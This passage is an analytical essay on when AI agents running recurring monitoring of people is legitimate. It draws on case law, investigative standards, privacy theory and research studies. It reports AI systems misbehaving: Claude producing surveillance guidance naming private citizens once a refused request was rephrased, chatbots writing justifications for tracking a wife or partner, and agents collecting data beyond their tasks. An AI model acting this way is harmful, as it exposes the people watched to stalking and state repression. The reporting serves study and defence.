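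Under the protocol, selecting items by hand is preferable to collecting them automatically in bulk, though bulk collection is sometimes appropriate. Investigators who collect too much may not know what they hold, which makes the material harder to protect. The protocol also warns that persistent monitoring of individuals may require extra permission and safeguards in some countries.

Collecting too little is also a danger, because people delete posts and platforms remove them. An agent that saves relevant posts helps a war crimes investigator preserve evidence that a court or commission may later need. The investigator can discard whatever turns out to be irrelevant.

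The protocol also tells investigators to test several hypotheses and recommends that they look for evidence that clears a suspect as well as evidence against him. An agent told to "find proof that he is lying" would look only for evidence against him, and its user might mistake the one-sided file for a strong case.

Security measures protect the target as well as the investigator. The protocol calls for a risk assessment before work begins, regular reviews afterwards, and limits on who can open the files. A file on a suspected fraudster may contain his address and his children's names, so a leak could hurt people who did nothing wrong.

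Bellingcat, a group known for investigations based on public information, applies similar limits to its own staff. Its *Editorial Standards & Practices* bars researchers from going beyond what is "reasonably required" to obtain evidence of suspected wrongdoing. They may not harass people or steal information, and they give anyone they accuse a reasonable time to reply. A human employee must check any result from generative AI.

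Bellingcat's *Principles for Data Collection* (2020) adds questions about harm, such as what would happen if the information were wrong or out of date. One of its examples is a video filmed from a human rights activist's home. Publishing the location might help prove a crime, but it could also help the authorities find the activist.

The professions disagree most about deception. *Ethical considerations for open-source investigations into international crimes* explains that journalists are often not allowed to misrepresent who they are, whereas human rights researchers may use invented identities to protect themselves and others. Bellingcat allows researchers to disguise their identity online only for targeted investigations in the public interest, and tells them not to involve bystanders needlessly. The Berkeley Protocol warns that joining a closed group under false pretences may violate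 the target's privacy and taint the evidence.

Hiding one's identity while reading a public page is much less serious than posing as a friend to gain someone's trust. A war crimes suspect might use a visitor's name to find and threaten the investigator, so reading anonymously is a reasonable precaution. Posing as a friend persuades the target to reveal things he has chosen not to publish. An agent makes this deception easier because it can keep up a false friendship for months without tiring.

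These standards depend on colleagues, editors or courts who can object. Bellingcat's *Notes from the Digital Field* (2023) describes a staff committee that debates ethical dilemmas and advises on them. A man investigating his neighbour alone has no such committee, and the agent may be the only participant able to question him.

### *Hayes v Willoughby*

An investigation can begin with a reasonable suspicion and turn into harassment. In *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013), the UK Supreme Court had to decide when that happens. Michael Willoughby had worked for a company managed by Timothy Hayes, and the two fell out in 2002. From late 2003, Willoughby accused Hayes of fraud, embezzlement and tax evasion in a long series of letters to public bodies. He exchanged at least 400 communications with just one of them, the Official Receiver, who investigates failed companies. The Official Receiver, the police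 and the trade department all looked into the claims and found no basis for them.

Willoughby also intruded on Hayes's private life. He obtained confidential information about Hayes's mental health from his former wife and passed it to others. He suggested to Hayes's doctor that Hayes had forged the doctor's signature on sick notes, and he left a message for Hayes's landlord saying that Hayes was about to go bankrupt.

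By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, nobody disputed that this was harassment. But the Protection from Harassment Act, the law behind Britain's stalking offence, has a defence for conduct pursued "for the purpose of preventing or detecting crime". The trial judge accepted the defence because Willoughby sincerely believed that Hayes was a criminal. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision by four to one.

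Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, thought sincerity was too weak a test, because many people who harass others are "obsessives and cranks" who believe they are entitled to do so. But he also rejected a test of reasonableness, since the Act already has a separate defence for reasonable conduct. He chose rationality, which falls between the two. To have the purpose of preventing or detecting crime, a person must have done two things:

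1. thought rationally about the material that suggests a crime
2. formed the view that the conduct was an appropriate way to prevent or detect it

The test requires good faith and some logical connection between the evidence and the watcher's reasons. A watcher can pass it and still be mistaken, or even unreasonable. If he fails it, the law treats him as never having had the purpose he claims.

Willoughby had said that the companies' bank statements would prove or refute his allegations. The Official Receiver examined them and reported to him in June 2007 that they did not support his case. Both sides accepted that he had a defence until then. He lost that defence because he carried on afterwards regardless of the evidence. The judge recorded that the public bodies perceived him as moving on to another allegation whenever someone refuted one.

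Lord Reed, in dissent, objected that Parliament had not written rationality into the Act, and that juries would struggle to tell irrational conduct from merely unreasonable conduct. He also feared that the ruling would expose investigative journalists to lawsuits. His worry about juries is serious because the boundary is vague. Willoughby's case was easier than most because he had named the evidence that would settle the question.

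A user setting up a standing task can also say at the start what evidence would settle the question. For example, a woman who suspects that a builder took deposits for work he never intended to do can name his company accounts or a trading standards decision. If that evidence clears him and she asks the agent to look into his divorce instead, she is probably no longer investigating the deposits.

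The rationality test is a low standard for ethics, because the court was deciding when someone loses a defence to a crime. Mixed motives don't defeat the defence as long as detecting crime is the main motive. An investigator who passes the test may still collect far more information than is needed to answer the question.

### The legitimate interests test

European data protection law comes closer to a general test of proportionality, meaning that monitoring should be no more intrusive than a legitimate aim needs. According to EU Law Analysis (2024), organisations that rely on legitimate interests instead of consent must meet three conditions. The UK regulator explains a matching test in ICO's *What is the 'legitimate interests' basis?*:

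1. **Purpose:** the organisation has a legitimate interest, with a specific benefit or outcome in mind.
2. **Necessity:** using the data helps to achieve that purpose, and no less intrusive method would reasonably do so.
3. **Balancing:** the interests, rights and freedoms of the person concerned do not override that interest.

Suppose a man lent a former friend £4,000, and the friend has moved without leaving an address. Recovering the money is a legitimate purpose. The lender needs an address to start a court claim, so searching for one may be necessary, but a daily summary of the friend's posts isn't. The balance between their interests probably favours the lender, because people who owe money should expect their creditors to look for them. The ICO reaches the same conclusion about a finance company that uses a debt collection agency to find a customer who has moved. Once the lender has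 the address, the search should stop.

A former boyfriend who is merely curious would have a weak case under the same test. The law doesn't rule out trivial interests, but the ICO says they are more likely to be outweighed. His former girlfriend wouldn't expect daily monitoring and would probably object to it, and both count against him.

The UK has since removed the balancing step for some purposes. A separate basis, "recognised legitimate interest", took effect on 5 February 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026). It applies to a fixed list of purposes, including detecting and preventing crime, and anyone relying on it must still show necessity. A campaigner like Willoughby might welcome not having to weigh his target's interests, but he would struggle to show that more digging was necessary after he had found his answer in the bank statements.

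### Ryneš and the household exemption

The lender and the former boyfriend might both argue that data protection law doesn't apply to them, because it exempts a "purely personal or household activity". The Court of Justice of the European Union read that exemption narrowly in *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014).

František Ryneš, who lived in the Czech Republic, fixed a camera under the eaves of his family's home after repeated attacks on it. The camera recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone broke a window with a catapult, the recording helped identify two suspects. One of them complained, and the Czech data protection office fined Ryneš for recording people without their consent and without informing them.

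The court held that the exemption didn't cover the camera because it recorded a public space, and so pointed outwards from his private setting. The exemption does cover keeping an address book, even though it contains information about other people. Losing the exemption didn't make the recording unlawful, and the court said the law could take account of his legitimate interest in protecting his family and property.

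A standing task that follows one outsider resembles the camera more than the address book, because it collects information automatically and is entirely about the target's life. On that reading, the former boyfriend would need a lawful basis for his daily reports, and he probably has none.

The comparison is not conclusive. The court decided the case under an older directive, and the preamble to the regulation that replaced it says that household activity can include social networking and other online activity. A court might therefore exempt a man who reads public posts and keeps his notes to himself. His case would be much weaker if he shared the reports or if they covered her movements. The preamble also says that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for such activities, so an AI company may have duties even when its user is exempt.

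### Alerts about men women might date

A woman about to meet a stranger has a good reason to look him up. Tea, an American app, lets women post men's names and photographs, ask whether other women know them, and set alerts for a particular name. If a man has abused three women who have never met, the app could let a fourth learn about all three cases. Official records often don't include such abuse, because many victims never go to the police.

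The same design makes errors hard to correct. A post may be false, exaggerated or about another man with the same name. The app is for women only, so the accused man may never see the post or have a chance to answer it. Alerts can make this worse because they deliver each new claim without showing whether anyone has checked it. Five posts might come from five victims, or from one angry former partner and four friends who believed her.

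Tea also put its users at risk. In July 2025, the company confirmed that intruders had accessed about 72,000 images, including some 13,000 selfies and identity documents that women had submitted to verify their identities. The news site 404 Media then reported that more than 1.1 million private messages had also been exposed. That October, Apple removed Tea and TeaOnHer, a rival app on which men posted about women, from its App Store over problems with moderation and privacy.

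In England and Wales, people already in a relationship have a more careful alternative. Under a scheme known as Clare's Law, they can ask the police whether a partner has a history of abuse, and the police decide whether to tell them. This protects better against false accusations, but it can reveal only what the police know.

An agent could help a woman before a first date by confirming the man's identity and looking for relevant court records. If it includes accusations from an app, it should label them as unverified. Weak evidence would be enough for her to decide not to meet him, because he has no right to a date. But it would not justify sending the accusations to his employer, or monitoring him after she has decided not to see him.

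### How well AI agents profile people

Compiling a profile used to take a skilled investigator hours or days. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles one from little more than a person's name and affiliation. In a test on 30 researchers who had agreed to take part, it produced profiles with over 90% factual accuracy in under ten minutes and for less than $3 each. It also outperformed human analysts. At that price, rebuilding someone's profile every day for a year would cost less than $1,100.

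Researchers leave an unusually detailed public trail of papers and staff pages, so the agent might find less about a plumber. Even with over 90% accuracy, several facts in a profile of 100 could be false, and one of them might be a criminal conviction that belongs to somebody else.

Leaving out a name protects people less than it once did. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models could link pseudonymous accounts to the people behind them. In the best result, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. That is accurate enough to be dangerous, but an investigator who acted on every proposed match would still accuse the wrong person one time in ten.

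Success in identifying people depends heavily on the material. *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports 43 verified matches from 1,250 anonymised interviews with people about their work, or 3.4%. The researchers had no list of the real identities, so they couldn't measure the risk precisely. Even 3.4% matters to someone who gave an interview believing it would be anonymous.

Agents also tend to collect more data than a task requires. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested ten agents, and all of them collected data outside the scope of their tasks, at rates from about 7% to 52%. Agents that completed more tasks generally collected more of this data. The models were old by late 2026, and the study covered general tasks rather than investigations of people. But the result suggests that more capable agents won't automatically collect only what they need, so someone has to build that limit into the task.

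### Surveillance for governments

States can already use these abilities against people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July. The users included state-aligned groups, contractors and commercial surveillance firms, and some cases were linked to China, Iran and Mali. They used Claude to sort social media posts, build files on dissidents and religious minorities, and write software for monitoring whole populations.

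Some of these operations had abusive purposes, though their templates, daily reports and quality checks made them look professional. One group looked for leverage over religious leaders, and another sought out Uyghurs in Syria who still had family in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities could reach those relatives. Because such monitoring aims at continuing power over people, no finding would give the operators a reason to stop.

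In Mali, a consultant built a system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Its operator asked to have the warrant requirement removed from the part that compiles a file on any phone number, and the system kept the data indefinitely. Both choices contradict the professional standards, which call for permission and limits on collection.

Claude's refusals were inconsistent. It declined one request for a report on suppressing unrest, but when the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control", including close monitoring of their movements. In another case, it complied over many sessions. OpenAI had described similar users a year earlier in *PRC-linked abuse* (2025). One asked ChatGPT to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT gave only public information that did not name them.

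Anthropic banned the accounts, but that did not always stop the surveillance. The Malian system ran on local models, so it could continue without Claude. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but not fundamentally changing whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*).

None of the surveillance cases Anthropic describes involves a private person watching someone they know. That doesn't show such monitoring is rare, because the company chose notable and novel cases. A jealous husband's daily report on his wife would also be much harder to spot than a state's file on thousands of people, because it may look like any other scheduled search.

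## Whether any single feature can decide

It would be easier to tell a jealous husband's daily report from an ordinary scheduled search if one feature of the request settled the matter. Five features are popular candidates. Each gives a simple rule, under which recurring monitoring is acceptable if it meets the condition and unacceptable if it doesn't:

- Consent: the target has given valid consent, which is informed, free, specific and revocable.
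- Relationship: the watcher is the target's parent, child, partner or other close relative.
- Public figure: the target holds public office or is famous.
- Public information: the agent uses only pages that anyone can open without logging in.
- Good purpose: the watcher wants to protect someone from harm or to inform the public.

Some of the eleven cases need more detail before the rules can apply. Both parents want to keep their child safe, but the 16-year-old has objected to the summary. The mother has agreed to the daily check. The father can no longer understand the question, and his son's agent reports only unusual payments and nights away from home. The investigator spends six weeks looking for evidence of paid work. The husband suspects an affair and secretly reads his wife's messages. The last two watchers, like the reporter, the fan and the investigator, use only public pages.

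In the table, ✗ marks an answer that disagrees with the most defensible verdict.

| Case | Verdict | Consent | Relationship | Public figure | Public information | Good purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, 9-year-old | Acceptable | Forbids ✗ | Allows | Forbids ✗ | Forbids ✗ | Allows |
| Parent, 16-year-old | Wrong | Forbids | Allows ✗ | Forbids | Forbids | Allows ✗ |
| Daughter, mother who agreed | Acceptable | Allows | Allows | Forbids ✗ | Forbids ✗ | Allows |
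| Son, father with dementia | Acceptable | Forbids ✗ | Allows | Forbids ✗ | Forbids ✗ | Allows |
| Woman, her own name | Acceptable | Allows | Forbids ✗ | Forbids ✗ | Allows | Allows |
| Reporter, minister | Acceptable | Forbids ✗ | Forbids ✗ | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Fan, singer's public events | Acceptable | Forbids ✗ | Forbids ✗ | Allows | Allows | Forbids ✗ |
| Investigator, suspected fraudster | Acceptable | Forbids ✗ | Forbids ✗ | Forbids ✗ | Allows | Allows |
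| Husband, wife | Wrong | Forbids | Allows ✗ | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Man, former girlfriend | Wrong | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows ✗ | Forbids |
| Survivor, abuser | Acceptable | Forbids ✗ | Forbids ✗ | Forbids ✗ | Allows | Allows |
| Wrong answers | | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

In all six cases the consent rule gets wrong here, it refuses legitimate monitoring. It can also allow too much, because a target's valid consent doesn't cover the friends whose messages an agent reads in her inbox. People may also mistake a click for valid consent. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that a basic flaw of relying on notice and consent is that it assumes people can understand everything relevant when they agree.

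The relationship rule does worst, because it lets the husband monitor his wife and stops the survivor from monitoring her abuser. Some chatbots have made a similar mistake. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked six chatbots to write justifications for digital abuse, including tracking. Four refused fewer than 1% of the requests. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most, but they failed to refuse 4.4 and 10.8 times as often, respectively, when the victim was a wife or partner as when she was a stranger or acquaintance. The researchers deliberately included many requests that had already got past a chatbot, so these ratios don't describe everyday use, and they didn't test standing tasks. Still, the results suggest that the word "wife" can make a harmful request look more acceptable to a chatbot.

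The public figure rule gives the right result for the minister and the singer only because the people watching them ask for suitable things. The same rule would let the fan track the singer's hotels. The public information rule permits the former boyfriend's monitoring and forbids all three kinds of care that depend on private information.

The good purpose rule makes only two mistakes, partly because deciding whether a purpose is "good" already takes much of the judgement that a rule is supposed to replace. The rule also doesn't limit methods. A daughter who sincerely wants to protect her mother could monitor her even after her mother refused, and the son could read his father's old letters in case one mentioned a fraudster.

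Combining the five rules doesn't solve the problem. Accepting every task that at least one rule allows would let through all three wrongful watchers, while requiring all five rules to allow a task would forbid everything on the list. A more complex formula based only on the rules' answers would also fail, because those answers are identical for the 9-year-old, the 16-year-old and the father with dementia. Unlike the other two, the 16-year-old can judge most dangers for herself, and none of the rules takes that into account.

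### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity replaces yes-or-no rules with a fuller description of how information moves. Her 2019 paper *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. A flow is appropriate if it fits the legitimate norms of its social context, such as healthcare, education or family life. A patient loses no privacy by telling a doctor about an illness, but the doctor would violate the patient's privacy by telling an employer.

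Describing a flow of information requires five facts: who sends it, who receives it, who it is about, what type it is, and on what terms it moves. Nissenbaum calls the terms "transmission principles", which include consent, notice, confidence, legal compulsion and reciprocity.

The terms on which people are observed can change even when the information seems equally public. People on a street can see who is looking at them, but not who is watching through a camera. Nissenbaum makes this point in reply to the argument that a street camera shows only what any passer-by could see. A runner whose log an agent copies every morning likewise can't see who is watching.

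To apply the theory, an analyst identifies the context, describes the flow of information, and compares it with the existing norms. If the flow breaks a norm, the analyst then evaluates the flow against the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. The daughter's wellbeing check and a husband's location check show how this works.

| | Daughter's wellbeing check | Husband's location check |
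|---|---|---|
| Context | Family care | Marriage |
| Sender | The mother, through a sensor she agreed to | The wife's phone, through an account in his name |
| Recipient | Her daughter | Her husband |
| Subject | The mother | The wife |
| Type of information | Whether she was up by ten | Where she is every hour |
| Terms | With her agreement, in confidence, until she stops it | Without her agreement, and he shares nothing in return |

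Adult children often ask their parents whether they are well, so most of the daughter's daily check on her mother fits an existing norm. But on the phone her mother decides each day what to say, whereas a sensor reports automatically, so the analyst has to evaluate that change. The check passes because both women benefit if help comes quickly, the mother's power to stop the check protects her independence, and a daily sign that she is up serves family care. It could fail if a single fact changed, for instance if the reports went to a brother who wanted to sell the mother's house.

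The husband might appeal to "reciprocal transparency", which Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, describes as often a strong norm in marriage. But under that norm, both spouses normally tell each other where they have been. Here the phone reports on the wife without her agreement, and her husband reveals nothing about himself. He gains some reassurance, while she loses the freedom to see a friend or a lawyer unnoticed. The check also treats her as his subordinate and replaces the trust that marriage depends on, so it fails on all three grounds.

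The theory also has a weakness when applied to location data. Its norms cover meaningful information, such as a visit to a clinic. Nissenbaum accepts that bare GPS coordinates seem to have no such meaning and can therefore fall outside the norms entirely. An agent that can look up an address should treat the coordinates as if they already included whatever it could infer from them.

The five facts also leave out what the recipient does with the information. Two people could learn that a man has moved, and one could use the news to avoid him while the other uses it to confront him. Anupam Datta, who has worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, has urged adding use as a sixth fact, and Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded.

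### Customs that favour the watcher

Contextual integrity favors existing norms by default, because Nissenbaum presumes that they reflect a settled compromise between many interests. But some norms reflect one group's power over another. In a community that expects husbands to supervise their wives, the husband's hourly check would fit the norm, and an analyst who checked only for that fit would find nothing wrong.

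The wife may share the expectation. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI responds to coercive control, cites research showing that women in controlling relationships come to blame themselves for resisting. So asking her what is normal in a marriage might only confirm the custom.

Nissenbaum anticipates this objection and hopes that a full evaluation will reveal "the tyranny of convention". She adds that the analyst can evaluate a flow directly, without finding an older practice to compare it with. This reply works only if the evaluation uses values from outside the custom. Someone who believes that marriage exists to uphold a husband's authority will conclude that the hourly check serves that purpose. The wife's equal standing has to override it. Nissenbaum includes ethical values of this kind, but gives no rule for resolving conflicts between them and the purposes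 of a context.

Diamantis reports a related criticism by James Rule, who doubts that conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusion from the same facts. Diamantis is mainly worried about lawsuits, in which companies can afford to argue at length about what the norms are. A husband who describes his marriage to an agent has a similar advantage, because his wife isn't there to contradict him. Contextual integrity is therefore better for identifying what an agent has changed than for deciding whether a custom is just.

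### Macnish's tests

The philosopher Kevin Macnish begins with the harm of surveillance instead of with custom. Macnish (2014), in *Just Surveillance*, treats all surveillance without consent as harmful, and asks when something else outweighs the harm. The tests come from just war theory, a long tradition of thought about when a country may go to war and how it may fight. Macnish doesn't claim that surveillance is like war, only that both involve harm that needs a justification and limits. The main tests are:

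1. Cause: is there a good reason for the surveillance?
2. Intention: is that the watcher's real reason?
3. Authority: is this watcher entitled to carry it out?
4. Necessity: would less harmful methods fail?
5. Chance of success: is the surveillance likely to achieve its aim?
6. Proportionality: is the harm in proportion to the reason, both overall and for each method?

Macnish adds that watchers should declare what they are doing and aim at legitimate targets. Surveillance that passes every test is justified, but no single test is sufficient. Every test is necessary except authority, which Macnish calls desirable.

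Macnish (2015) argues in *Justifying Surveillance* that a secret investigation can still meet the declaration requirement, because the watcher can declare the surveillance to someone other than the target, as police do when they ask for a warrant. An insurance investigator could similarly declare it to a supervisor.

The insurer whose claimant may be working for a removals firm has cause to monitor him if it has evidence, such as a tip from a former colleague. It can hire a licensed investigator to do this. Questioning the man first might lead him to hide the work. Checking the firm's public pages for six weeks could well settle the question and would reveal little else about him, so the monitoring would be legitimate.

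The husband who suspects an affair is a harder case for Macnish, who writes that a grounded suspicion "may justify my partner monitoring my behaviour". That remark is about cause, and a good cause alone doesn't justify monitoring. The husband can ask his wife or leave her, so secret monitoring isn't necessary. It is also disproportionate, because her messages reveal her health, her worries and her friends' secrets as well as any affair.

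Macnish also discusses Glenn Michael, who monitored his ex-wife and the woman he suspected was her lover to get evidence for a custody dispute. The judge accepted that the child would be better off with him. Macnish leaves open whether Michael had the authority to monitor her, but argues that his interest in the outcome was not enough to give him that authority, because otherwise people could spy on anyone who interested them.

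These tests suit monitoring based on suspicion better than monitoring meant as care. A legitimate target is usually someone who has done wrong, or who seems to have done so on the evidence, and a father with dementia has done nothing wrong. Macnish also links close parental monitoring to reasonable grounds for suspicion, which would probably rule out a routine summary for a 9-year-old. The tests would suit care better if evidence of danger to the target could replace evidence of guilt. The father's past payments to a fraudster would then be a cause for monitoring, and the 9-year-old's age would be part of one.

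### Proportionality without a number

Two people can agree that monitoring should be proportionate and still disagree about whether a daily check is excessive. No unit measures both a mother's privacy and her risk of falling. Macnish acknowledges in *An Eye for an Eye* that people often demand proportionate surveillance but rarely explain what it would look like, beyond an intuition that some acts go too far.

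But many comparisons don't need a number. Macnish argues, for example, that hacking into an email account is easier to justify for catching a foreign spy than for catching an employee suspected of stealing paper clips. A watcher can also compare two versions of the same task. If an alert about unusual payments would protect a father just as well as a full list of his purchases would, the full list is disproportionate, whatever the exact value of his privacy.

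Comparing ways of monitoring by how intrusive they are doesn't settle the question when even the least intrusive one that works is very intrusive. For example, a parent may be able to detect a serious danger to a teenager only by reading the teenager's private messages. The comparison then shows what the parent has to weigh, but reasonable people may still disagree.

### Whether the wish to know counts as a reason

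Macnish argues that only certain benefits and harms should count towards proportionality. The satisfaction a watcher gets from knowing about the target may not be one of those benefits, because counting it would give a more obsessed watcher a stronger case for monitoring.

Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, examines two arguments for ignoring some preferences. One comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people should have. A white applicant might support a law school's exclusion of black applicants because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that a theory based on satisfying preferences should ignore external ones, because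 otherwise what people get would depend partly on how much others like or respect them.

The husband's wish for peace of mind is a personal preference, while his wish that his wife stop seeing her friends is an external one, so Dworkin would ignore it. But Chang notes that Dworkin doesn't define a "good". If the definition is broad enough, the husband can turn his external preference into a personal one by saying he would enjoy knowing she was at home.

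Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected that ignoring them undercounts the people who hold them. Chang's better argument is that preferences count because everyone deserves equal concern, so a preference that denies someone equal concern contradicts the reason for counting it. This argument works well against a man who thinks his wife's wishes matter less than his own.

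The economist John Harsanyi held that antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, should not count morally. He argued that our moral duties to other people come from general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't require anyone to help him hurt another. So a former boyfriend who wants a woman to feel watched has no claim to help, however strong his wish.

Chang explains that giving less weight to such wishes wouldn't be enough, because if each had even a small value, a large enough crowd could outweigh any victim. Four hundred people who would enjoy frightening a singer would then have a better claim to know which hotel she is staying at than one person would.

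Dworkin's rule also excludes kind wishes about other people, which seems too strict. The daughter's wish that her mother be safe is external, so it wouldn't count. That makes little difference while her mother wants the check, because the mother's own wish counts. If the mother refuses, the rule rightly prevents her daughter's wish from overriding hers.

Neither theory excludes ordinary curiosity. A fan who wonders where a singer is staying may have only good intentions. This curiosity is a weak reason, and the singer's interest in sleeping safely easily outweighs it.

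### An assistant that serves its user

Dworkin and Harsanyi considered how a society should weigh everyone's preferences. An assistant built only to satisfy its user has a more basic problem, because it gives the target's preferences no weight at all. Disregarding the user's malicious preferences would stop some stalkers, but a merely curious man would still get his reports, however much they frightened the woman he was watching.

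One solution is to serve what the user would want on reflection. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi distinguishes people's actual preferences from their informed ones, which they would have if they knew and used all the relevant facts. He doesn't count compulsions, such as constant handwashing, as genuine preferences. A man who checks his former girlfriend's profile fifty times a day may wish he could stop, so an assistant could decline to help for his own sake. Declining wouldn't be coercion. Harsanyi compares this to refusing to buy an alcoholic another drink, which people may do even though they may not stop him from drinking by force.

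But a calm, well-informed stalker may want exactly what he asked for. Harsanyi has a separate standard for such cases, whether a preference respects other people's morally protected interests. An assistant applying this standard would have to consider the woman's interest in living without fear, even though she isn't its user.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes training general-purpose assistants to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than to satisfy preferences. A good assistant respects other people's values, might dissuade an angry user from causing harm, and might refuse to harm someone directly. On this view, refusing to help a stalker is part of being a good assistant. But the standards could still be bad, since people who think husbands should supervise their wives might train an assistant to help husbands do so.

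The paper suggests a partial remedy: giving more weight to the people a harm affects most directly. It even suggests that some people, such as copyright holders, might have a veto over certain uses. But giving every target a veto would bring back the consent rule and let the minister stop the reporter's monitoring.

### Vetoes and weights

A veto is a feature that rules out a standing task no matter what else favours it, while a weight only makes the task easier or harder to justify. One can test a proposed veto by imagining a case in which everything else favours monitoring and asking whether the monitoring would still be wrong.

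Coercion passes this test if it means getting access by threatening harm that the watcher has no right to cause. Even a husband who sincerely fears that his wife will hurt herself may not threaten her to get access to her phone. A looser definition would forbid too much, including a parent making monitoring a condition of giving a child a tablet, or a court ordering an offender to wear a tracking tag.

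A court order forbidding one person to approach or contact another should also be a veto. It should cover friends who monitor the protected person for the restrained person. If he says he has to know where she is in order to avoid her, he can ask the court which places to avoid. The hardest case is a survivor whose abuser has lied to get an order against her. The veto would deprive her of useful warnings, though she could still challenge the order and ask the police for help. An exception for everyone who considers an order unjust would be worse, because many dangerous people would claim it.

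Secret access to an adult's accounts is too broad a category to be a veto, because it can be justified for a son with the right power of attorney, or for a wife on the night her suicidal husband is missing. The veto should cover repeated access to the accounts of an adult who is able to consent, when the person seeking access has neither that adult's consent nor legal authority. Even this narrower veto could block something valuable, such as an activist's secret access to a suspected war criminal's email. But professional investigators already accept similar limits, and a private user's assistant should not break into accounts on the basis of an accusation.

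This veto applies to a method whatever the reason for using it. Just war theory similarly rules out means that are evil in themselves. Macnish asks whether any surveillance methods are evil in themselves, and suggests mind reading as a possible example.

A target's refusal is enough to rule out monitoring only when the target can make the decision and the monitoring is for their own good, as with the mother who declines a wellbeing check.

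Malice alone does not make monitoring illegitimate either, although it does nothing to justify it. A lender who hates a former friend may still look up his address if the friend owes him money, because the debt is a good enough reason.

Most other features are weights, and the same feature can count for or against monitoring.

| Feature | Favours monitoring when | Counts against it when |
|---|---|---|
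| Closeness | The target relies on the watcher for care | The watcher can punish the target |
| Public role | The task covers how the target uses power | The task reveals where the target sleeps |
| Public information | The target published it for people like the watcher | The agent combines it into a daily routine |
| Purpose | It is specific and has an end | It changes whenever the watcher gets an answer |
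| Notice | The target can object and change the arrangement | The watcher uses it to frighten the target |
| Repetition | The danger can change from day to day | One check would answer the question |

Several features weighed together can decide against monitoring even when no single one rules it out. The former boyfriend may have made no threats, be under no court order, and read only public pages. But he has no purpose beyond wanting to know about a woman who no longer answers him, and his agent's daily reports could show him where to find her.

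## What an AI agent can know and how it should respond

Whether monitoring is acceptable depends heavily on the watcher's relationship to the person, that person's consent and the purpose, but an agent usually has only the watcher's word for all three. For example, if a man has no good reason to monitor his former girlfriend, an agent would learn this only if he admitted it. He could instead claim to be her brother, or say that she agreed and that he is worried about her.

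### Claims and observations

A claim is strong evidence only if honest people make it much more often than dishonest ones. A devoted daughter and a stalker are about equally likely to say "I'm worried about her," so the statement should barely change an agent's estimate of who it is dealing with. Documents are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a marriage certificate doesn't prove that a wife agreed to be monitored, and her husband may have forged her letter of consent or made her sign it.

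The task a user requests is better evidence of their purpose than the reason they give for it. A man who wants his former girlfriend's address can easily change his story, but he still has to ask for the address.

| What the agent can observe | A worrying sign | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Type of information | The user wants to know where she sleeps or when she is alone | A carer needs to find a father who gets lost |
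| Secrecy | The user asks the agent to leave no trace in her account | A survivor is hiding her searches from her abuser |
| Credentials | The name on the account isn't the user's, or the login code goes to someone else's phone | A son has the right power of attorney |
| Blocking or objection | She has blocked the user, or a message in his own inbox asks him to stop | A minister blocks critical reporters |
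| Changes to the task | After an empty report, the user asks for more sources and more detail | A new threat has appeared |

No single sign in the table is conclusive, but several together can be. If a woman has blocked a user and he asks the agent to find out where she sleeps without leaving a trace, the agent should decline, however moving his explanation is.

An agent should look for these signs only in the conversation and in material the task already covers. Searching the woman's other accounts to find out whether she objected would itself be a form of monitoring.

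### How chatbots respond to requests about partners

The best evidence on how AI systems react to such signs comes from a test by Lyu and colleagues, who asked six chatbots to justify digital abuse. Each request combined four facts.

| Fact | Versions |
|---|---|
| Relationship | Married or living together; long-term partner; former partner; early dating; stranger |
| Behaviour | Sharing intimate images; tracking and monitoring; repeated sexual messages; threats |
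| Consent history | Never agreed; agreed in a different situation; withdrew consent; unclear |
| Resistance | Silence or avoidance; saying she was uncomfortable; a clear no; blocking, reporting or seeing a lawyer |

The researchers worded each of these 320 combinations in five ways, which gave 1,600 prompts per chatbot. Four chatbots (Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash) refused almost none of the prompts. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%.

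Claude's 54 failures were concentrated in tracking and monitoring, where it failed on 9.25% of prompts, compared with at most 1.75% for any other behaviour. Thirty of the failures concerned a wife or live-in partner, and only one concerned a stranger. In most of the 54, Claude included a warning but still wrote the justification. It typically acknowledged that the behaviour was wrong, then presented it as openness or care within a committed relationship. Counting only replies without a warning as failures lowers Claude's failure rate from 3.4% to 0.7%.

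A partner label had a 4.4-fold effect for ChatGPT and a 10.8-fold effect for Claude. These figures come from 300 pairs of prompts that were identical except for a label such as "my wife" or "a stranger", so other differences in wording can't explain the effect.

Claude failed 29 times when the woman had only gone quiet or avoided the man, but once when she had blocked him, reported him or consulted a lawyer. ChatGPT's failure rate fell less, from 20.5% to 9.0%. However, the prompts stated her resistance, and a real watcher has good reason to leave it out, so an agent would have to notice a block without being told.

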